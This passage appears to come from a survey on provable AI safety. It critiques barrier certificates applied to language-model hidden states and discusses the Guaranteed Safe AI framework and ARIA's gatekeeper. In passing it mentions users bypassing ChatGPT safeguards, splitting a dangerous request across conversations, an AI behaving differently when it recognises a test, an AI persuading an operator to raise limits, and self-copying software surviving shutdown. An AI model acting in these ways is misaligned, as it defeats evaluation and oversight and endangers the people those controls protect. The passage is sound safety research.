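The assumed dynamics make this easy to prove. If u is unrestricted, some input satisfies the barrier condition wherever the gradient of B is not zero. Almost any smooth classifier therefore qualifies, even one trained on random labels. The equation describes how the method edits a hidden state, but the language model computes the next hidden state from the text. In a standard transformer, editing a layer's output affects that layer's output for the next token only through the choice of token, and a different token can change the hidden state abruptly. Tran and colleagues use the equation only as a one-step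 approximation and check B again at each token. This is sensible engineering, but it does not provide the induction over all future tokens that a barrier certificate does.

The theorem also holds for any B that meets its smoothness assumptions, whether or not B is related to harm. If the classifier labels a harmful answer safe, the theorem guarantees only that the hidden state stays on the safe side of the boundary. The paper therefore makes its guarantee conditional on B capturing the intended property and claims no worst-case guarantee for the text.

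The later effects of a text depend on people and events outside the hidden state. B could be negative at every token even if someone asked for the parts of a dangerous procedure in separate conversations, received an innocuous answer to each, and combined the answers.

Other work defines the barrier on the text. Tran and colleagues describe it as deriving barriers from text classifiers and solving an optimisation problem while the model writes. The text so far is a better state than one layer's hidden state because, if the model's weights are fixed, it determines the probabilities of the next token. A filter can append a candidate token and evaluate B on the result without assuming an equation for the dynamics. It can also simply end the answer while the text is still acceptable. However, a classifier still defines the unsafe set, and for a whole conversation the barrier condition would also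 have to hold for every message the user might send.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose proving safety properties of advanced AI systems in general. Their approach has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI affects the world;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which provides a checkable guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

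A barrier certificate is one possible form of that guarantee. The world model would supply the dynamics, the specification would supply the unsafe set, and the verifier would prove the conditions on B. The definition also allows upper bounds on the probability of harm, and requires the world model to cover all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to overestimate them.

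Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. An AI could also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Even for a self-driving car, a million miles without intervention is evidence only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude from such a record that the failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but at 95 per cent confidence it only rules out rates above about three per million.

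David Dalrymple also led Safeguarded AI, a programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched in 2024 with £59 million. It planned to use AI to help build the world models and proofs, and a verified "gatekeeper" to control what less trusted AI systems may do in areas such as energy networks.

Language models can already write some of the necessary proofs, as LLM2Cert does for small control systems. The other two parts may be harder, especially when people are involved. We can measure the minimum force of a car's brakes, but we have no comparable limit on what people might do with an AI's advice. If a conservative world model allowed every possible human response, almost any useful answer could lead to harm, so the verifier would reject nearly all of them. Jing and Nakahira's example of a child hidden behind a bus raises the same problem on a small scale, but there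 the car can still pass slowly even when the worst case is assumed. Assigning probabilities to human behaviour would make the model less restrictive, but these probabilities can change after deployment as people adapt to the AI system.

The specification is also difficult to write because, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge, neither harm nor causation is easy to formalise in general. They suggest combining several specifications or defining harm for a particular context. Defining harm is much more feasible in a narrow domain. For an AI that only sets the output of power stations, the unsafe set could consist of overloaded lines and frequencies outside the permitted range. The proof would then cover those failures, but not the AI persuading an operator to raise the limits.

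The world model also has to stay accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, and they advise assuming that conditions will shift. One response is to monitor the model's predictions and shut the AI down when they fail. Like any fallback, this works only if the system can still reach a safe state. A power grid, for example, would need another controller to take over immediately. Shutting down an AI also does not undo the effects of dangerous instructions it has already published or self-copying software it has already released.
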